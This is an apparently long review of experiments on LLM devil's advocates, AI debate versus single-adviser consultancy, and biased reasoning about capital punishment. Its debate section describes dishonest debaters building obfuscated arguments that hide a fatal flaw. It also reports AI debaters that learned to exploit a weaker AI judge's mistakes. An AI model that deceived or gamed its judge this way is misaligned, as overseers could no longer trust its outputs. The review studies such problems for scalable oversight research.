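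Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) review the research on human devil's advocates in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* and conclude that the technique can make groups re-examine their reasoning more often and reach better decisions. But dissent is most powerful when it comes from people who really disagree, which is hard to imitate when playing a part. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers that compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues on the same weakness. The role can also be unpleasant, since people who keep disagreeing may worry that the group will reject them.

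Sincere dissent could work better than assigned dissent for at least two reasons. People who believe a case may argue it better, and their disagreement is itself evidence, unlike an assigned objection. A language model might argue as well as a believer, and it doesn't risk friendships in the group by objecting, but its dissent is still assigned and so doesn't provide that evidence.

Few researchers have tried using a language model as a devil's advocate. *Who Does What?* reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decisions supported by language models. Eight of them used a model to supply counterarguments, and two used one to voice or support minority opinions.

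### An advocate against an AI adviser

Chiang and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, members read a profile and made their own predictions, then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp. They discussed the case by text chat and predicted again, and the majority's prediction became the group's.

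The researchers had biased RiskComp's training data by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten prior crimes. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Two of each group's eight cases involved such defendants, so RiskComp was right about 56% of the time on average. Participants had no warning of this weakness. In the practice cases, RiskComp was right six times out of eight, and every Black defendant had many prior crimes.

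The advocate was GPT-3.5, and the experiment compared five set-ups:

- no advocate (24 groups)
- three short criticisms of RiskComp's prediction at the start of the discussion (28 groups)
- three short criticisms of the majority's first prediction at the start (23 groups)
- an interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp's prediction throughout the discussion (28 groups)
- an interactive advocate that argued against the majority's first prediction throughout (17 groups)

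Each time someone sent a message, the interactive advocate went through up to three steps:

1. It classified the message as an analysis of the case, a question to the group, or neither. It replied only to analyses.
2. It checked whether the analysis agreed with the prediction it had to oppose. If not, it stayed silent.
3. If so, it used the whole discussion so far to write one or two sentences challenging the participant's reasoning.

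The advocate therefore challenged only people who agreed with its target. When its target was RiskComp, it opposed the predictions whether they were right or wrong.

### What happened to accuracy

Only the interactive advocate against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The estimated effect was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues used this unit to allow for differences in case difficulty. One standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most about 50 percentage points, so the gain was at most about 7 points, or roughly half a case out of eight.

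This evidence is fragile. The experiment compared four kinds of advocate with no advocate, and a standard correction for four comparisons would leave the result well short of significance. The result also covers only people who finished the tasks. Chiang and colleagues did not ask the others why they left, and some could have left because the advocate irritated them.

The experiment did not show that any advocate reduced over-reliance. When RiskComp was wrong, groups with an advocate followed it about as often as groups without one, and none of the differences was significant. Interactive advocates seemed to do slightly better here than advocates that spoke only at the start, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.063).

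When RiskComp was right, groups that had read three criticisms of its prediction followed it slightly more often than groups with no advocate (p = 0.062). If this difference isn't due to chance, the criticisms may have been so weak that they reassured people. Each was under 20 words, and many were questions.

In a task with two options, accuracy can rise only if groups follow wrong predictions less often or right ones more often. The interactive advocate must have improved accuracy in one or both of these ways, but the experiment was too small to show which. General doubt about RiskComp does not explain the improvement, because RiskComp was right slightly more than half the time, and groups that simply trusted it less would have become slightly less accurate. If the improvement is real, these groups probably got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

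Most of the improvement came on the kinds of case in RiskComp's training data (p = 0.069). Groups did not reliably improve on Black defendants with few prior crimes, where RiskComp made the most mistakes and a good objection was most needed. The strongest objection was that RiskComp's training data included no such defendants, but the advocate knew only what RiskComp had predicted, not how the researchers had trained it. One of the opening criticisms rightly raised the question of whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but neither the advocate nor the group had the information to answer it.

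Advocates that argued against the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments weren't creative or persuasive enough to change the majority's mind, or that being challenged made people less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. These results are mildly encouraging for paired objections, which, like the advocate that opposed RiskComp, target the AI's case.

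### The best groups felt they had done worst

Groups that faced the interactive advocate against RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest, at an average of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups that had read three criticisms of RiskComp at the start. Compared with groups that had no advocate, the groups with the interactive advocate also found their teammates' information less useful (3.82 compared with 4.41) and had discussions about 200 words longer.

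Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument lowered the ratings by causing discomfort or discord. The lower ratings might also reflect a more realistic view of a hard task. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, talking to an AI adviser made people far more confident but no more accurate, so a little less confidence could be an improvement. However, the harsher ratings of teammates fit discomfort or discord better.

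How well people think they did is a poor guide to whether a devil's advocate helps, and a developer who relied on it would have rejected the only design that raised accuracy.

### Groups with unequal power

A devil's advocate might also help people who already disagree but are afraid to say so. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", with roles assigned at random. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus, although everyone received the same pay.

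The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability, which favoured a safe option, and juniors had instructions to prove themselves with a bold choice. Each group discussed one decision without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this channel.

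The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating by juniors | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without being punished for it. The AI's own counterarguments did not increase it, but juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. One said the AI's dissent made them feel less like the only person who stood out.

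The private channel made juniors feel less safe, although it was meant to protect them. Several had expected their views to carry more weight coming from the AI, but then saw the seniors ignore those views. Juniors also had to write to the AI while following the discussion, then wait for its next turn. They typed more with the private channel than without AI (about 709 characters versus 578), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages.

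None of this changed the decisions much. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues describe the outcomes as largely unchanged even when the AI's counterarguments made people more satisfied. A group can evidently feel better about a decision because somebody argued against it, without giving the argument any more influence. Readers shown a paired objection could likewise accept the conclusion as before but feel that it has passed a test.

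The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether following the junior would have been wiser. Only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, which makes the averages imprecise. The 2025 study by Lee and colleagues reports on 48 people in 12 groups that received only the AI's own counterarguments. Its average safety score for juniors and the spread of those scores exactly match those in the later study. The two studies probably share data, so they should not count as independent evidence.

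### Objecting only when agreement comes early

The advocates described so far objected to a fixed target or on a fixed schedule. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a facilitator that objected only when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member knew some facts the others did not, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

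After each message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate by presenting an alternative. The devil's advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without objection. The facilitator used the highest-scoring intervention if it scored above 70. The facilitator was not told the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best.

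Without a facilitator, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With one, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5%), both when the facilitator addressed the whole group and when it messaged each member privately. This effect is larger and better supported than the one Chiang and colleagues found, but nobody knows how much of it came from the devil's advocate. Nearly everyone also saw a summary, which could help people combine scattered facts even if no one raised an objection.

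The scoring also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether right or wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one in favour of the best candidate. This tendency to agree could also produce more unanimous votes for a wrong candidate.

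It is also unclear how far the result applies to philosophy. In the hiring task, a group goes wrong mainly because someone has not mentioned a fact, and almost any delay gives that person another chance to mention it. But people who disagree about whether anyone can have moral knowledge may all have the same facts. Córdova and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such a facilitator helps when there is no decisive fact or no correct answer.

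### Whether an AI's dissent seems sincere

In the experiment with seniors and juniors, everyone knew which messages came from the AI, and some seniors gave them little weight for that reason. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Several participants thought they might have paid more attention to the same messages from a person. Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted as the group's did, so it seemed to be disagreeing for the sake of it rather than out of conviction. A devil's advocate that always opposes the majority can hardly avoid this, because it has to change sides whenever the majority does.

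The private channel shows that sincere dissent helps only if the audience can see that it is sincere. When the AI relayed a junior's message, the opinion was a real colleague's, but to the seniors it looked like one more assigned objection from a machine, which they could dismiss without contradicting anyone in the room. This explanation relies on interviews, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing it directly by labeling AI messages as coming from either a human or an AI.

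People can take an objection seriously even when they know it is artificial. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students, each working alone, to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After finishing a first draft, a third of the students just reviewed their work. Another third read guidance on how different groups of residents and officials might object. The rest saw eight objections from an AI system, in two rounds of four, and knew that the system had made them up.

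Students who saw the AI's objections edited an average of 1.93 of their ideas, compared with 0.53 among those who only reviewed their work. One student had planned to prioritize requests from the most active users, but deleted two features after the AI objected that this could turn the site into a popularity contest. One participant found it hard not to think about the objections because they had "some validity".

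Students who read the written guidance edited 1.60 ideas on average, not significantly fewer than those who saw the AI's objections. But they added only 0.80 new ideas, compared with 2.13 among those who only reviewed their work, and one said that wondering whether people would approve had stopped all their new ideas. Students who saw the AI's objections added 1.27, not significantly different from either of the other groups. Specific objections may therefore discourage people less than a general instruction to expect opposition, but the evidence is weak. Han and Martelaro counted changes and asked students to rate their own work, so more editing doesn't necessarily mean better designs.

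These students had reason to want criticism because they were improving their own drafts and could use whatever helped. The seniors had already settled on an option, and the AI was getting in the way. In the experiments described by Stanford, readers were even more receptive to arguments against their views when they thought AI had written them, but those readers had no colleagues they might want to agree with. Someone reading alone may therefore consider an artificial objection more fairly than a group that has nearly reached a decision.

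As with the hotel reviews, a model's dissent is more informative if the model objects only when it really disagrees. Objecting only sometimes is not enough. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator objected when a discussion seemed hasty, so its objection was a sign that the group had agreed quickly, not that the group had chosen the wrong candidate.

### Whether groups learn to ignore it

GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the same argument or produced questions about information that the profiles did not contain. Chiang and colleagues report that participants in some groups made fun of it, grew frustrated or decided to ignore it within a single session. In one group, a participant responded to its suggestion to look beyond a defendant's criminal record by saying that someone with 19 prior crimes left "no time to rethink". Other groups answered its questions readily, and some praised the questions.

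Better models should repeat themselves less, but that may not be enough to keep people's attention. The GPT-4o advocate in the 2025 study by Lee and colleagues had a filter that compared each new message with its earlier ones to avoid duplicates. Even so, one senior said that the AI had made them think at first, but that they tended to ignore it as the 20-minute discussion went on. These are individual remarks, and no experiment here measured attention over weeks of use, but someone who sees an objection under every chatbot answer would have many more chances to lose interest.

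Córdova and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting a threshold for interventions and checking in pilot conversations that the facilitator did not interrupt too often. Lee and colleagues suggest that groups could be required to reply to each counterargument, or update a quick rating, before they vote. They have not tested this, and a compulsory reply could become as automatic as closing a pop-up window.

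Giving people control over the objections also has a drawback. Han and Martelaro let students mark parts of their designs that the AI should not challenge again. Eleven of the 15 students used this to protect ideas they already had, such as adding a chatbot, usually because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks or that they could solve the problems later. They may have been right, but the option also let them shield the ideas they were most attached to from further criticism.

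## Experiments comparing two opposed AI advisers with one

A paired objection gives the opposing side one turn, whereas in debate two AI systems argue for opposing answers and reply to each other before a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Each system would choose which answer to defend, a person would decide which system had said the most true and useful things, and training would reward the winner.

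Most experiments have tested a narrower case, in which researchers assign one AI system the right answer and another a wrong one, then measure how often a judge picks correctly. They usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. The difference in accuracy shows how much hearing an opponent helps the judge.

### Why debate might favour the truth

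The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

They illustrate this with an informal game. Two players see a photograph of a cat, which is hidden from the judge, and one of them has to claim it shows a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel. When the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the same small rectangle. Each lie needs another to support it, until the players disagree about a single pixel and the honest player can reveal it. Philosophical disagreements, however, rarely come down to something the judge can look at.

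Irving and colleagues also use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, to show why replies matter. Suppose the judge can make only simple checks:

- With one step, an AI system wins if it can find an argument that the judge accepts.
- With two steps, it wins only if the judge accepts the argument whatever objection an opponent raises.
- With more steps, the judge can also deal with objections that sound right but have a hidden flaw of their own.

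An argument paired with the best available objection is the two-step game, which works if the judge can tell whether the objection succeeds. With many more steps and perfect players, debate could in theory settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because human judges make mistakes and AI systems don't play perfectly.

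The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified handwritten digits correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could keep changing its answer. An opponent may therefore be more useful when the other side has committed to a definite claim. However, the players could not lie about the pixels, whereas a language model can invent its evidence.

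### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes physics debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

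The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on, which produces a long argument in which almost every step is correct. If one of 50 steps is false, a judge who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

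Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it, although a mathematical test shows that it has factors. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than X and none larger than X, so it has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know reliably which one to attack.

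Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this trick. But in the physics debates, they found no way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and complicated, and a dishonest critic can insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

A system that writes paired objections could face the same difficulty. If it can't find the false step in an argument, it can only attack the conclusion, and the reader can't tell whether the argument is unsound or the objection is unfounded. A chatbot's defense of a moral theory over several pages has many more steps where an error could go unnoticed than an argument with two premises.

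Barnes and Christiano had more success with ambiguity. A dishonest debater can use a vague phrase and decide later what it meant. Their remedy is cross-examination. A copy of the AI debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. In the argument about moral knowledge, an author who switched between *some* and *most* thoughtful people would have to choose one meaning under cross-examination or be caught using both. A paired objection can point out the ambiguity but can't make the author choose a meaning.

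### Making the author find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with obfuscated arguments by giving the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
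4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator does not have to locate the flaw, and it wins if neither system can. With RSA-2048, it could doubt both of the dishonest claims. The prover would then have to show that one of those doubts was unreasonable, which it can't do without more information about where the factors lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. The price is that some correct arguments lose as well. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and needs all of them. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the whole argument is 90% likely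 to be right. If each is 99% likely, that falls to 37%. An argument this delicate may lose even if every step is true. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

The proof also assumes that a person can judge the smallest claims correctly. The argument about moral knowledge is stable enough, because it has only two premises and a small change in the probability of either makes little difference. But the debate would soon depend on a general principle about disagreement and knowledge, and thoughtful judges may differ on whether that principle is true.

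### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments, which have had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. These debates were about as short as an argument with one objection, so pairing the two may also achieve little.

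Later experiments let the debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates between two people and 74% after consultancy with one person (p = 0.04). With AI advisers, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, and the difference was not significant.

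One reason is that the AI debaters used their evidence badly. They quoted the text less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to keep them from being misled. If the consultant were a model that defended falsehoods as well as GPT-4.5 did in Jones and colleagues' study, an opponent would probably help judges more.

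Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find that human judges were significantly more accurate with AI debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could take part (p = 0.048). Judges were equally accurate in the two kinds of debate, so interacting with the debaters did not improve their accuracy. This is encouraging for paired objections, because a reader usually can't question whoever wrote the objection. However, the debaters in the finished transcripts had answered each other.

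When a text is hidden from the judge, one debater can quote an important passage that the other left out. In philosophy, readers can usually see the whole argument already but lack a good reason to doubt it. Philosophy is therefore closer to the tasks without a hidden text that Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied in 2024, with AI models as judges. In those tasks, according to the review by Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently improve on asking the judge directly. The review also cites a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

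### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate helps people whose beliefs could distort their judgement. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true or false, gave their confidence, then took part in a debate or a consultancy and answered again. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played all the advisers and had sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, and participants could ask questions.

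Each row of the table covers 216 to 448 sessions of each kind. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show how often judges ended up agreeing with a consultant who was right and with one who was wrong.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Agreed with a right consultant | Agreed with a wrong consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 86% | 71% |
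| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 82% | 53% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 84% | 63% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped judges with mainstream views the most, since they were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The two groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, with mainstream judges agreeing with 71% of wrong consultants and sceptics with only 53%. Sceptics may have been more suspicious of a single adviser and so had less to gain from a second one.

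The paper's summary also presents debate as helping sceptics by 4.7 points, the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. This difference is not significant according to the main text (p = 0.2), but it is significant according to a caption. The sceptics started about 3 points lower before consultancy than before debate, so their accuracy improved by only 2 points more with debate.

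Debate helped partly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics' answer changes did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

Consultants in this experiment were right only about half the time, which makes consultancy look less useful than a good chatbot would be. The break-even formula can correct for this. When the consultant was wrong, judges were right 37% of the time, so hearing both sides would have raised their accuracy by about 33 points, to 70%. When the consultant was right, judges were right 84% of the time, so hearing both sides would have lowered it by about 14 points. The two methods therefore break even when the consultant is right 70% of the time (33/47). If people reacted the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they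 would do better with that adviser alone.

Discrimination would still nearly double, from 21 to 40 points, if the consultant's answer were counted as the advice in both cases. The debates therefore did more than make people doubt everything.

Debate also improved people's sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

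### Unfamiliar questions about science

Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Of the 507, 92 judged a single debate and then answered the question it was about, and 80 took part in a consultancy. Most of the others took part in tests of transfer to a related question or group discussion.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics. For supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether humans had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, that the US government in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or that it had funded research into them and given up. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements so that anyone with the wrong general belief would tend to choose them. They did not ask experts in each field to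 check the statements.

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, the honest side cited Concorde's commercial flights, and the other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants had no sources to check. People in the consultancy group could question the consultant, while those in the debate group only read the debate.

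| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | −2.5 points |

The improvement after debate was significant (p = 0.028) and the decline after consultancy was not (p = 1.0), but this does not establish that the two changes differ. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of that in people. Based on a rough calculation from their figures, the difference between the changes is 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 36. Final accuracy differed by only 9 points, with an interval from about −6 to 24. The evidence therefore favours debate, but less clearly than it might appear from the two p-values.

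The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so if participants had learned nothing and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. That rise alone would be more than half of the improvement. With only 92 people, even the final 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing.

One way to allow for the different starting points is to look separately at people who began with the right answer and people who began with the wrong one:

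| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong and became right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and became wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected mistakes no more often than consultancy did, but far fewer people gave up a right answer with debate, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment showed the same pattern. If the pattern extends to paired objections, they might do more to stop a bad argument from misleading people than to correct people who are already mistaken.

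Prior beliefs still had a strong effect. Among people who began with the correct general belief, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Among those who began with an incorrect one, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Most of this second group still chose the false statement after reading a good case against it. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, although accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 after debate. High confidence was still some indication of accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with people who went on to discuss the debate, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where the debaters could quote a hidden text, judges who had read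 a debate and were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time, and 65% of judgements met that threshold.

### Whether the benefit transfers

An objection would be more valuable if it taught readers something they could use to answer other questions. Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about US policy, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

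Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the new one. The 58.4% was not significantly above chance, though Carro and colleagues describe the increase as a sign that the benefit transfers. People who answered the question they had read about scored almost the same, 57.6%, but the interval for that difference runs from −15 to 13 points, so the true effects could be quite different.

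The kind of transfer the experiment tested is also fairly easy. Someone who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners existed can use that fact to answer the second question. Readers of philosophy would need to transfer a way of reasoning, such as asking whether a principle meets its own standard, and the experiment did not test that.

### When the wrong side is more convincing

Of the 23 people who changed their answer to a question after Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself on it, 19 changed to the right answer. This supports the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, at least when the disagreement is about a fact.

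Evidence from discussions among AI judges suggests the opposite. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with either a right or a wrong general belief, had each copy read a debate, and then let them discuss it in groups of three. When outnumbered, copies that had started with the right belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those that had started with the wrong belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time.

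This could mean that the wrong positions were more persuasive, or that models instructed to hold a wrong belief held it more stubbornly. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it reversed in groups that combined different models. The result justifies further study, but it is hardly evidence that human readers find false answers more convincing.

AI judges did not consistently benefit from the debates either. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not significant. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 27% when it came second. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A developer who uses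 a model to decide whether an objection defeats an argument should therefore test that model with the two sides in both orders.

Combining several people's judgements may be more reliable. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing a debate together made people more confident but no more accurate. Readers of an argument paired with an objection might likewise do better to compare independent judgements than to talk until they agree.

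### Reducing the opponent to one objection

None of these experiments shows how much of the benefit would remain if the opponent had only one turn. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so neither could answer the other until the second round. When an argument is followed by a single objection, the direct response comes sooner, but the objection gets no reply. The failures that Parrish and colleagues reported suggest that the length of the exchange may matter, though their debates also differed from the successful ones in other ways.

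Researchers could test this by showing people the same debates cut off after one, two, three or more statements. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar test on questions where people are prone to bias, to see whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. To study paired objections, researchers would also need an objection that attacks the argument without defending the opposite answer, because most debaters do both.

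In the experiments by Rahman and Carro and their colleagues, the advisers were assigned opposing answers and exactly one was right, so a reader who found a flaw in one case had a reason to accept the other. A paired objection can show that an argument is unsound even when its conclusion is true, and people used to picking a winner might then reject both.

Training could change the results too. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which AI debaters trained against a weaker AI judge gave it more accurate answers to mathematical problems but also learned to exploit its mistakes. A model rewarded whenever its objection changed a reader's mind would have a similar incentive to exploit the reader's mistakes. Readers of a paired objection would have to notice such tricks themselves, because the other side has no chance to expose them as it would in a full debate.

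The largest gap is between questions of fact and questions of philosophy. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where people may not give up a mistaken moral feeling even when the argument against it is good. They also mention belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who began with a wrong general belief mostly kept the wrong answer, even though the debate was about a plain matter of fact and most of them probably had little attachment to it.

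Carro and colleagues deliberately left out questions without a verifiable answer. For such questions, they could have measured whether debate changed people's minds, but not whether it improved their judgement.

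## Studies of moral and philosophical arguments

Researchers can detect some faults in reasoning even when nobody knows the right answer. If people rate the same evidence differently depending on their prior beliefs, or change their verdict when the order of the cases changes, something other than the quality of the argument is influencing them.

### Mixed evidence about capital punishment

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed two made-up studies to 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. One study found that capital punishment deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. Deterrence is a factual question, but most people's views on capital punishment also depend on their moral beliefs.

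The students first read each study's result and then a fuller account, with criticisms of the method and the researchers' replies. In a later version of the materials, for example, one study compares neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. Critics object that a different set of states might have given the opposite result, and the researchers reply that they tried another set and found similar results. Each study therefore resembled an argument with an answered objection.

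Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the students' average ratings of how convincing the studies were, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| Study | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Found that capital punishment deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Found that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Lord, Ross and Lepper use the term biased assimilation for the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view easily and to look for flaws in evidence against it. By the end of their study, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

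The criticisms may have made this worse. After reading only the result of the study that found no deterrence, supporters reported moving 0.7 points against capital punishment. After reading the details, criticisms and replies, they reported moving 0.7 points in favour. Opponents showed the same reversal after the other study. This suggests that an objection can give readers a reason to dismiss an argument they already dislike. But the students read the criticisms together with the details and replies, so the criticisms may not have caused the change. Guess and Coppock also did not find the reversal when they repeated the experiment.

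Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker than arguments that fitted their beliefs.

### What happens with a control group

A weakness of the 1979 experiment is that it relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people reported moving apart over capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's views before and after the evidence has found that the two sides moved apart. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao report that some individuals do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. They suggest that this comes from thinking about the topic, not from the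 new evidence.

Second, every student saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly assigning each participant two reports. Each report presented evidence that capital punishment reduces crime, evidence that it increases crime, or data with no clear pattern. The study had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

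Of these, 118 read one report on each side, as the Stanford students had. Their responses replicated the earlier results. Supporters found the favourable report 4.1 points more convincing than the unfavourable one, and opponents found it 2.2 points less convincing. The two groups also said the evidence had pushed them in opposite directions.

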